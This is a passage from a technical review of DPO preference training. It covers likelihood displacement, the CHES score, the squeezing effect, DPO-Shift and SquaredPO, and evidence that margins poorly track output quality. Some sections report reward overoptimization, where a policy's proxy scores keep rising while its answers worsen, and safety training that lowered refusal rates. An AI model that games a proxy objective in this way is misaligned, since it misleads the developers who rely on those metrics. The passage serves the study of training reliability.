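The variants differ from the chosen token only in a capital letter or a leading space, so a shift towards them changes nothing for the reader. But when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

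Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues used one example and one token in their experiment, and found similar results without the fine-tuning and with IPO instead of DPO. So none of those factors is necessary for displacement, although they may make it worse.

A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and has another vector, the unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, a score that the softmax function converts into a probability. When the chosen and rejected responses are each a single token, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Treating hidden embeddings as free parameters, Razin and colleagues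 proved that the change in any third token's probability depends on how well its unembedding aligns with this difference.

Suppose that unembeddings have two coordinates and that the first measures negation. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). "Never" has more negation than "No", so subtracting "Never" from "No" gives a vector, (−1, 1), that points away from negation. Moving the hidden embedding in that direction changes the logit of "Yes" by +3, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Never" by −3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. The training step also adjusts the unembedding of "No" in a way that raises its logit, so "No" becomes less probable only if this increase is too small to make up for the loss.

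### Similar responses and the CHES score

In longer responses, every token follows a different stretch of text and so has its own hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to this case and derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, of a pair:

CHES = H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

H₊ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all tokens of the chosen response, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected one. The full theory multiplies each product of two embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all these coefficients to one after finding that most are positive.

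Under the condition for entanglement, the chosen response becomes less likely when g₊·g₋ − ‖g₊‖² is positive. The score has the same form but uses embeddings instead of gradients. It takes much less compute to calculate because embeddings need only one forward pass over the dataset.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained three fresh copies of each model on each subset. The subsets' order by score exactly matched their order by displacement. The chosen responses became less likely in the high-scoring subsets and more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. Two other measures, the edit distance between the texts and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

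Some of this predictive power may come from response length. Hidden embeddings tend to point in similar directions, and for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback more than 99% of their inner products were positive. If all embeddings were the same unit vector, a pair with 100 chosen and 200 rejected tokens would have a CHES score of 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000, while swapping the lengths would give −20,000. In the real data, high-scoring pairs did often have a longer rejected response. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version of the score in their filtering experiments.

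### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024) gives another account of where the probability goes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their framework, in which the effect of one training example on another response is the product of three factors: the slope of the loss on the training example, the similarity of the two inputs in the network, and a softmax term that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Ren and Sutherland use this framework to describe the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves probability to the response that is already most likely.

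The effect follows from the softmax function. A step that reduces the log-probability of one response lowers its logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that response's current probability, so the likeliest response gets the largest boost. Take four responses and a step of size 1 against the rejected one:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest response | 70% | 80.3% |
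| Chosen response | 20% | 13.9% |
| Unrelated response | 9% | 5.6% |
| Rejected response | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected response started at only 1%, so most of the ten percentage points gained by the most likely response came from the chosen and unrelated responses. If the rejected response had started at 70% instead, the same step would have reduced it to 59.5% and raised the other three. The harm therefore arises when training keeps pushing down a response that is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise links the effect to such "easy negatives" in models that handle both images and text.

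This calculation leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response. For a single-token pair, that push would cancel the boost to the most likely token. In longer responses, the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one mostly act on tokens that follow different text, so they only partly cancel.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how training on Anthropic HH changed the log-probabilities of different responses in Pythia-410M, a small model. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, a log-ratio difference of 14.45 before multiplying by β. Unrelated responses fell by 27.55, more than the rejected ones, while the model's most likely response gained 5.85.

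They also tested whether pushing down already unlikely responses causes the damage. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor that shrinks as the rejected response becomes improbable. With the gate, the chosen responses rose by 1.17 to 1.30 and unrelated ones fell by only 1.42 to 3.86. The log-ratio difference was also smaller, at 8.48 to 8.90, so the ungated run had larger margins but did far more damage to the rest of the distribution.

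The size of the effect varies a great deal. With ordinary DPO on Anthropic HH, the chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses rose by 1.13.

### Harmless displacement and lost refusals

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They expect displacement to be benign in much of ordinary training because many models have improved at following instructions after DPO, but they found catastrophic displacement in safety training.

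The goal of one experiment was to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model generated two responses to each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labeled them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. The models were trained on 85% of the prompts and tested on the rest.

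DPO reduced the loss, but the models refused less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the test prompts. The data contained no examples that rewarded helpfulness, so no other training goal competed with refusal.

The cause was that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to raise that of another much like it. As with "No" and "Never", probability moved to the opposite kind of answer, in this case compliance. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals are an unlikely explanation.

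Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, most of which contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Training on these pairs prevented the drop and increased refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop but increased refusal rates by less. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from varied models caused no displacement.

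The filter worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more. The smaller dataset might explain part of the benefit, though the UltraFeedback subsets were all the same size and their results still differed in line with their CHES scores. Having to discard at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback, and Razin and colleagues did not test whether such filtering helps in general instruction-following. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) challenges the practice of dropping pairs that cause displacement and proposes training on them differently.

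In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for methods like DPO.

### One pair or many

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for when a gradient step raises a response's probability. The rule compares how often the response wins its comparisons in the data with how often it should win according to the current implicit rewards. The response's probability rises if its observed win rate is higher than the expected one and falls if it is lower. If a response has no comparisons, its probability doesn't change.

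The rule predicts no displacement in a dataset with one label per pair. Each chosen response has won 100% of its comparisons, while σ(m) is always below 100%, so every step should raise that response's probability. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the chosen response did become more likely and the rejected one less likely. Most other responses hardly changed in probability, but one that was similar in meaning to the chosen response became noticeably more likely. When they took a step on a large set of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely.

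They attribute the difference to similarities in meaning, which cause an update for one pair to affect others. Their formula contains the squared gradient of the response itself but no inner products with other responses, so it describes what would happen without entanglement. Similarity also explains why Razin and colleagues could produce displacement with one pair when Kim and colleagues did not. With a single pair, whether the chosen response becomes less likely depends on how similar it is to the rejected one, and more pairs add more chances for interference. A drop in a chosen response's likelihood is therefore weak evidence that its pair is mislabeled, since updates for other pairs may have caused it.

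### DPO-Shift: trading margin for probability

Yang and colleagues proposed a direct remedy, which multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(reward of chosen − f × reward of rejected)

With f = 1 this is ordinary DPO. A smaller f weakens the downward push on the rejected response. Compared with a DPO step from the same starting point, the chosen log-probability is higher by an amount proportional to (1 − f) × g₊·g₋. A smoothed version of implicit reward accuracy changes in proportion to (1 − f) × (g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²). The difference g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖² was negative for 81.7% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, so in most cases the method separates the responses less than DPO does but makes the chosen response more probable.

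DPO-Shift can make the chosen responses much more likely than DPO does. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback with each method and measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, on the chosen responses in the test set. Perplexity was 18.996 after DPO and 4.475 after DPO-Shift with f = 0.95, so the mean probability per token was about four times as high with DPO-Shift.

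Quality improved less clearly. On MT-Bench, where a GPT-4 model scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, Llama scored 6.513 with DPO, 6.738 with f = 0.9 and 6.444 with f = 0.95. It scored only 6.118 with f = 0.5, the setting that kept the chosen responses most likely. For Qwen 2-7B, no fixed f beat DPO, though some schedules that varied f during training helped. A high probability for chosen responses therefore doesn't guarantee quality either, because a model also needs to learn what to avoid.

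DPO-Shift does not work everywhere. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment with Pythia-410M, it reduced the fall in chosen log-probability only from 11.90 to 10.60.

### SquaredPO: a different penalty for drift

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) examines DPO's KL penalty as a possible source of displacement. The KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, each defined by a function f of the ratio t = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). With an f-divergence as the penalty, the implicit reward is β × f′(t), where f′ is the derivative of f. For KL, f(t) = t log t and f′(t) = log t + 1. The 1 cancels in the margin, which leaves the usual formula.

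Pipano and colleagues showed that DPO's loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises drift from the reference model only on responses that appear in the data. Suppose that some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as any in it, which is likely when a prompt has only two responses. The best policy under the weaker objective then gives every response in the data at most c times its reference probability, where c is the ratio at which f is lowest. For KL, c is 1/e, or about 0.37, so both chosen and rejected responses lose at least 63% of their probability. Avoiding this requires an f whose minimum is at 1 or higher, though that may not be enough.

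SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1. With t₊ and t₋ for the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (log t₊)/t₊ − β × (log t₋)/t₋)

SquaredPO is DPO with each log-ratio divided by the ratio, so β effectively grows as a response loses probability. At β = 0.01, a fall of 6 nats in the rejected response's log-probability adds 0.06 to the margin under DPO and about 24 under SquaredPO. The SquaredPO loss is then practically zero, so training stops pushing the rejected response down. An equal fall in the chosen response would subtract about 24 from the SquaredPO margin. Raising the chosen response's probability adds little, because (log t)/t, where t is the ratio, peaks at 0.37 when t reaches 2.7 and then declines. Margins under the two losses are on different scales and cannot be compared.

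Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs at β = 0.01 and tracked the probability of every chosen response. Of the responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. When they trained Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% for DPO and 1.64% for SquaredPO, so a drop in the first epoch does not predict continued decline under DPO in general.

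GPT-4 compared summaries from each trained model with those of the starting model on 512 validation posts. The table shows the trained model's win rate:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

After one epoch, SquaredPO had no advantage over DPO: its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.2%, against 29.6% for DPO, and the two were level on MT-Bench. SquaredPO outperformed DPO with longer training, when DPO's summaries became much worse than the starting model's. But SquaredPO never won more than about 51% of its comparisons with the starting model, so it avoided harm without clearly improving the summaries. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, which may have hurt its results.

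### Reading the chosen reward beside the margin

The margin is best read alongside the implicit reward of the chosen response, which is negative when that response has become less likely. Subtracting the margin from the chosen reward gives the rejected reward, so the margin and the chosen reward together show which of the three patterns has occurred.

A study of customer-service agents shows how this can help in choosing between training runs. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to use software tools on behalf of airline, retail, telecom and banking customers. Tang found points where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions, and used the successful action as the chosen response. This produced 161 pairs, on which Tang trained 16 versions of the model with different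 values of β, learning rates and numbers of steps. Three of them illustrate the result:

| Run | Chosen reward | Margin | Implicit reward accuracy | Outcome on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.20, 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| β = 0.20, 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| β = 0.15, 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | severe losses in airline and retail |

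Choosing by margin or by accuracy would have picked the worst of the three. Across all 16 runs, Tang found a positive chosen reward more informative than either. (Tang's formula for the chosen reward leaves out β, which does not affect the sign.)

The evidence comes from one model, without error bars, and the training pairs came from the same tasks used for evaluation. The runs with negative chosen rewards had trained for longer, so the chosen reward may partly reflect overtraining. Tang's chosen responses were actions from successful attempts, which a model should clearly keep producing. But a negative reward is less worrying when the chosen response is only the better of two poor answers.

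It is also useful to track when the chosen reward falls. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the chosen reward under ordinary DPO rose briefly at the start and then declined markedly after step 1,000, while the margin objective was still being met. A log of the margin alone would not have shown this decline. Individual pairs deserve as much attention as the mean. After one epoch in Pipano and colleagues' experiment, DPO had produced some extreme falls in chosen probability that did not occur under SquaredPO.

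The chosen reward still does not show which responses became more likely. It was negative both when Razin and colleagues' models moved from "Yes" to "yes" and when they moved from "No" to "Yes". Distinguishing a harmless change in capitalization from a reversed answer requires sampling from the trained model and reading its responses.

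## Observed training runs: whether margins track the quality of what the model writes

In most published DPO runs that tracked both margins and output quality, margins were a poor guide to quality. They often kept rising after the answers began to get worse, and sometimes rose while the answers stayed the same. Researchers call several of these outcomes overfitting, but they have different causes, and it takes different measurements to detect them.

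### Three kinds of overfitting

A generalisation gap appears when margins on training pairs grow faster than margins on held-out pairs, usually because the model has partly memorised the training pairs. The gap may do little harm, since held-out margins can still be improving.

A decline on held-out pairs is more serious, because the model's predictions about new pairs get worse. Accuracy may fall, but sometimes only the loss gets worse. Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of 1 on each of those and −1 on the rest. Its held-out loss is 0.613. If further training triples every margin, accuracy stays at 70% and the mean held-out margin rises from 0.4 to 1.2, but the loss rises to 0.949. That is worse than the 0.693 of an untrained model, because the model is confidently wrong about 30% of the pairs.

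Overoptimization means that the model's own answers get worse while its margins and accuracy keep improving, even on held-out pairs. The term comes from RLHF, where a policy's score from the reward model can keep rising after quality has stalled or fallen. Margins are computed on responses already in a dataset, so they don't directly measure the quality of the responses the model writes for users.

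### Overoptimization in DPO, IPO and SLiC

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimization in methods that have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β. The SLiC loss for a pair is max(0, 1 − m), so the pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin m reaches 1. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

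With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model increased. When β was low enough to let the policy move far, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest. Each run made a single pass through the data, so repeated training on the same pairs did not cause the decline. The 1B model drifted furthest and declined almost at once, while the 6.9B model held up better. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than the other two losses did, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

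Rafailov and colleagues fitted these results with a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

win rate = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and a fall more firmly than they support this formula.

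Neither implicit reward accuracy nor training loss identified the models with higher win rates. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Rafailov and colleagues describe these quantities as training statistics, so the result applies most directly to the values logged during training.

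The implicit reward of chosen responses on held-out data was more informative. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on chosen responses, so those responses resemble its own samples. The average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from the reference model is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy has moved, so the chosen reward should fall even in a healthy run. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the size of this fall and found the same rise and decline. In Tang's customer-service experiment, the better runs had a positive chosen reward, but summaries on TL;DR improved for a while as the chosen reward fell, so a negative value alone is not a reason to stop training.

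Long answers do not fully explain the decline either. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, and the 2.8B model still overoptimised. They attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains responses outside the data, which also makes Fisch and colleagues' degenerate optima possible. To check whether the problem appears outside language models, they trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three actions at each step, using a single preference between two paths as training data. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both paths less likely and moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

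The main results come from one summarisation dataset, TL;DR, and one family of small models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with Gemma-2-2B and on Anthropic HH, so the results are less likely to be peculiar to TL;DR. But β, the loss and the length of training affected the margins, the KL divergence and the summaries together, so the experiment cannot show that large margins caused the decline.

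### When ranking accuracy and win rate diverge

Chen and colleagues found that even the loss on held-out pairs can fail to reveal overoptimization. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one epoch and used AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge to assess 500 responses at various checkpoints. The win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together at first, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was also still falling, so a developer who stopped at the lowest test loss would have stopped too late.

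They also varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying its log-ratio between the two responses by a factor γ, which is 1 in ordinary DPO. They trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when γ was large. This supports the idea that the two measures agree while the policy stays near the reference model, but it does not show that distance from the reference model is the cause, because γ also changes how easily the model can fit each pair.

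They suggest this happens because pushing margins too far damages the general writing ability the model learned in pretraining, and ranking accuracy would not measure that damage.

Ranking accuracy improved only modestly, because DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking. At β = 0.1, if the reference model ranks a pair wrongly by 20 nats, the margin must exceed 2 to reverse the ranking. At a margin of 1, the loss on the pair has already fallen from 0.693 to 0.313 and its gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.27. Much of the possible reduction in loss therefore comes before the ranking reverses, and the updates that would reverse it get weaker. In Chen and colleagues' runs, DPO mostly widened margins on pairs that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

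Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy that a model would reach if it optimised DPO perfectly on the true proportions of annotators preferring each response. For Zephyr-7B-DPO on the AlpacaFarm validation data, the median over a range of β values was 99%, compared with an actual accuracy of 42%. Training for longer is not a practical way to close this gap, because in their own runs ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had started to rise.

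### High held-out accuracy without good answers

A model can rank new pairs almost perfectly and still be unable to write a correct answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the chosen response was a valid cycle and the rejected one was not. Its implicit reward accuracy was 100% on the training pairs and 99.3% on the test pairs. When asked to produce cycles, it got none right, even for networks in the training set.

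The authors also proved why this is possible. The implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ without the total probability of correct responses growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 2 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 485 million. If the reference model writes a correct answer with probability 10⁻³⁰, the trained model could therefore have perfect accuracy and still write one with a probability below 10⁻²¹.

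This evidence is unusually clean because a program can check a cycle without a judge model. But the task is extreme. In ordinary chat, the starting model can usually write a decent answer, so how well it ranks answers may be more closely connected to how well it writes them.

Held-out accuracy also depends on how closely the wording of the test responses matches that of the training responses. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Implicit reward accuracy was 100% on new statements with the same eight responses, but about 2% when those responses were paraphrased. Chance is about 50%, so training had reversed the preference for other wordings. Ordinary reward models trained from the same language models scored 100% on the paraphrases.

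The reason is how training on one response changes the scores of others. An ordinary reward model computes its score from a hidden representation of the whole response, which largely captures its meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of individual tokens. Raising one token's probability takes probability from others that could appear in the same place, which may include synonyms. Razin and colleagues proved that, for single-token responses and fixed hidden representations, an implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training continues.

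On real data the effect was smaller. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and measured the average accuracy:

| Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

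The implicit reward did worse on the original and reworded test pairs, but better on mathematics and code.

In an earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on three preference datasets. On test pairs from the same dataset, the implicit and ordinary reward models were about equally accurate. On pairs from other datasets, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The two studies disagree about accuracy on data similar to the training data, and about which kind of reward model is more accurate when the subject changes. They used different models and settings, so the size of the gap probably depends on the setup.

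Lin and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects the final model. They used each kind of reward model to label new responses by Gemma-2B, then trained Gemma-2B further with DPO. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with labels from the ordinary reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

### Larger margins, but worse or unchanged behaviour

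Studies from 2025 and 2026 add cases in which larger margins accompanied worse behaviour or had no visible effect on it.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, studied training without a reference model. Most of their experiments replaced RLHF's KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which rewards varied output. With Pythia 2.8B, none of these runs beat the starting model, even at learning rates 10 to 20 times lower than the one at which ordinary RLHF was stable. An entropy bonus grows when the policy makes its own responses less likely, so it does not correct drift as a KL penalty does.

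Çağatan and Akgün also trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and sets a target margin for every pair. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO overoptimised at every target they tried, and larger targets made the problem worse. In these runs, the log-probabilities of the responses also fell sharply. SimPO did much better at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Because they varied the target deliberately, this is closer to causal evidence than a correlation between checkpoints would be. But it comes from one small model with one seed per setting, and SimPO's margin compares length-normalised log-probabilities instead of implicit rewards.

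In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 20,000 pairs of safer and less safe responses from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. For each response, they estimated how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, which they call mutual information. They then split the pairs at the median difference in mutual information between the two responses and trained separate models on each half.

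The half with larger differences produced larger training margins but less safe models. Mistral-7B trained on the half with smaller differences scored 1.28% better on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, and 4% better on XSTest, another safety benchmark. It also scored 1.35% and 0.45% better on two general benchmarks. Qwen2-7B was also safer when trained on that half, but its general performance was about the same with either half.

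Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models overfitted the half with larger margins. But the two halves contained different pairs, which allows another explanation. Pairs whose responses differ more may be both easier to separate and less useful for teaching safety, in which case the larger margins and the weaker safety would not cause each other. Most of the differences in benchmark scores were also small. The result is a good reason not to choose a dataset by its training margins, but weak evidence that reducing the margins on a given dataset would make a model safer.

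Training metrics can improve with little change in a model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes an attempt to teach the previous version of a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. The model generated both responses in each pair, with a refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. After 153 steps at β = 0.1, the training accuracy was close to 100% and the mean margin was 1.03, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. Its behaviour was also unchanged on four prompts from the training set, so a generalisation gap cannot be the whole explanation.

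Likelihood displacement was not the cause either. The mean chosen reward was +0.85, which means the typical refusal in the data had become about 4,900 times more likely. The rejected responses had fallen to about a sixth of their original probability. A positive chosen reward was a good sign in Tang's experiment, but here it came with no improvement.

Menezes and colleagues point out that DPO measures the probabilities of two complete responses, supplying the correct preceding tokens at every step. When the model writes freely, its first few tokens largely determine whether it refuses. If it was almost certain to comply before training, refusals can become thousands of times more likely and still be rare. The proof about Hamiltonian cycles allows for the same outcome.

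Menezes and colleagues call the margin perfect, but margins have no maximum, and a margin of 1.03 gives the label a probability of only 74%. Longer training might have changed the model's behaviour. With 16 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate extends up to 19%. Two further attempts with DPO also failed, one of them on the newer model with about 28,400 pairs from other developers. Supervised training on refusals worked, and the final version of the newer model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out requests.

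### Why losses at different values of β are not comparable

Developers often try several values of β and compare the validation losses. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this can mislead them because the loss depends only on the product of β and the log-ratio difference h. A small h at a high β can therefore give the same loss as a large h at a low β.

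Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, then with β = 0.02 and half that learning rate. The validation losses were nearly identical, but one model's KL divergence from the reference model was about three times the other's, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset, HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs also had similar losses but differed about tenfold in KL divergence.

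β also affects the speed of training, because it multiplies the gradient. A low β is supposed to let the policy move further, but it also makes each step smaller. Kruzhilov describes the effect with a simple model in which training effectively stops once the slope of the loss with respect to h, which starts at β/2 in size, falls below some threshold τ. The log-ratio difference at that point is

h = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

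If β is below 2τ, the slope is too small from the start and the policy barely moves. As β increases, the final value of h rises to a peak at about β = 4.6τ and then falls. In the HelpSteer3 runs, which followed this pattern, the final KL divergence was close to zero at the lowest values of β, 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

Kruzhilov proposes a normalised loss that separates these effects:

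normalised loss = (DPO loss − log 2) / β

Subtracting log 2 makes the loss zero at the start for every β, and dividing by β removes the extra factor from the slope. For any β above zero, the best policy stays the same. The table shows two invented runs in which every pair has a margin of 0.4:

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Log-ratio difference h | 40 | 20 |
| DPO loss | 0.513 | 0.513 |
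| Normalised loss | −18.0 | −9.0 |

The normalised loss distinguishes the two runs but does not show which one produces better text. It tends to fall faster when the policy moves further, and an overoptimized policy has moved too far. The loss's lowest possible value, −log 2 / β, also depends on β. The loss is more useful for measuring how far the policy has moved than for choosing the best run.

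Kruzhilov compared the losses with and without normalisation in eight pairs of runs, adjusting the learning rates to make the steps equal, and found no statistically significant difference on AlpacaEval or on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The clearest effects came from plain gradient descent, whereas AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, hides much of β's influence on speed unless β is very small. With either optimiser, the loss depends only on the product βh.

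Implicit reward accuracy avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying a margin by a positive β does not change its sign. But accuracy is a poor substitute because it was only weakly related to the win rate in Rafailov and colleagues' runs.

### Which held-out measurements can help decide when to stop

The best-supported signal for when to stop training is the quality of new answers to held-out prompts. It is the only one of these measurements that measures overoptimization directly, and it showed the decline in experiments by both Rafailov and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. A developer can save checkpoints during the first epoch, generate answers from each, and stop when their quality starts to fall. The first checkpoints need to be early because some runs peaked after only a quarter of the data.

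The answers still need a reliable judge. Most of these studies relied on another language model, which may favour long answers or share the trained model's mistakes. For tasks such as mathematics or code, a program can often check the answers instead. A drop of two or three percentage points in win rate between checkpoints may also be chance, because with 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Picking the best of many checkpoints also favours lucky ones, so a fair estimate of the chosen checkpoint's quality requires a separate set of prompts.

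KL divergence from the reference model, measured on held-out prompts, is the next best choice. In Rafailov and colleagues' study of three losses and three model sizes, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. However, no single limit is safe for every setup. In Çağatan and Akgün's online experiments, the 2.8B model deteriorated badly at KL values similar to those at which the 1B and 6.9B models remained stable. A developer therefore has to judge some answers to find the turning point for each setup, and can then use the KL divergence to decide when to judge more. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen responses, the held-out chosen reward is an approximation that takes less compute.

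Held-out loss at a fixed β is useful mainly for setting the latest point at which to stop training. If it keeps rising, the model's predictions about new pairs are getting worse and there is little reason to continue. Chen and colleagues' run showed that continuing can be unsafe even while the loss is falling. The held-out pairs should also include paraphrased responses or responses from other sources, because Razin and colleagues found that a model can be accurate on familiar phrasing and fail completely on paraphrases.

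The mean held-out margin is less well supported as a sign of answer quality than any of these, since it can rise while the held-out loss gets worse. Training margins and training accuracy have the weakest support. They can confirm that the model is fitting its data, as they did for the Brazilian-Portuguese model, but they don't show whether its answers have improved.

These recommendations rest on patterns researchers found after training models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. No experiment compared models trained under different stopping rules chosen in advance. Replication can also be difficult. Çağatan and Akgün could not get DPO to outperform its starting model on Anthropic HH with either the original code or TRL, and their results varied widely from run to run.

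## Comparisons between groups: whether margins show which data a model neglects

An average margin can hide a group of pairs on which training has moved the model against the labels. Suppose that 90% of pairs have a mean margin of 2 and the other 10% have a mean margin of −1. The overall mean is 1.7. If further training moves the two group means to 3 and −3, the overall mean rises to 2.4, even though the model has moved much further against the labels in the small group.

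The overall mean is a micro average, which gives every pair equal weight. A macro average is the mean of the group means. In the example, the macro average falls from 0.5 to 0 while the micro average rises. But a macro average depends on how the researcher defines the groups. Dividing the large group into nine equal parts, each with a mean margin of 2, would raise the initial macro average from 0.5 to 1.7. Reporting each group's mean along with its number of pairs is safer.

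If one group has a lower margin than another, the model may be neglecting that group, but the labels, response length or the reference model can produce the same gap.

### Majority and minority opinions

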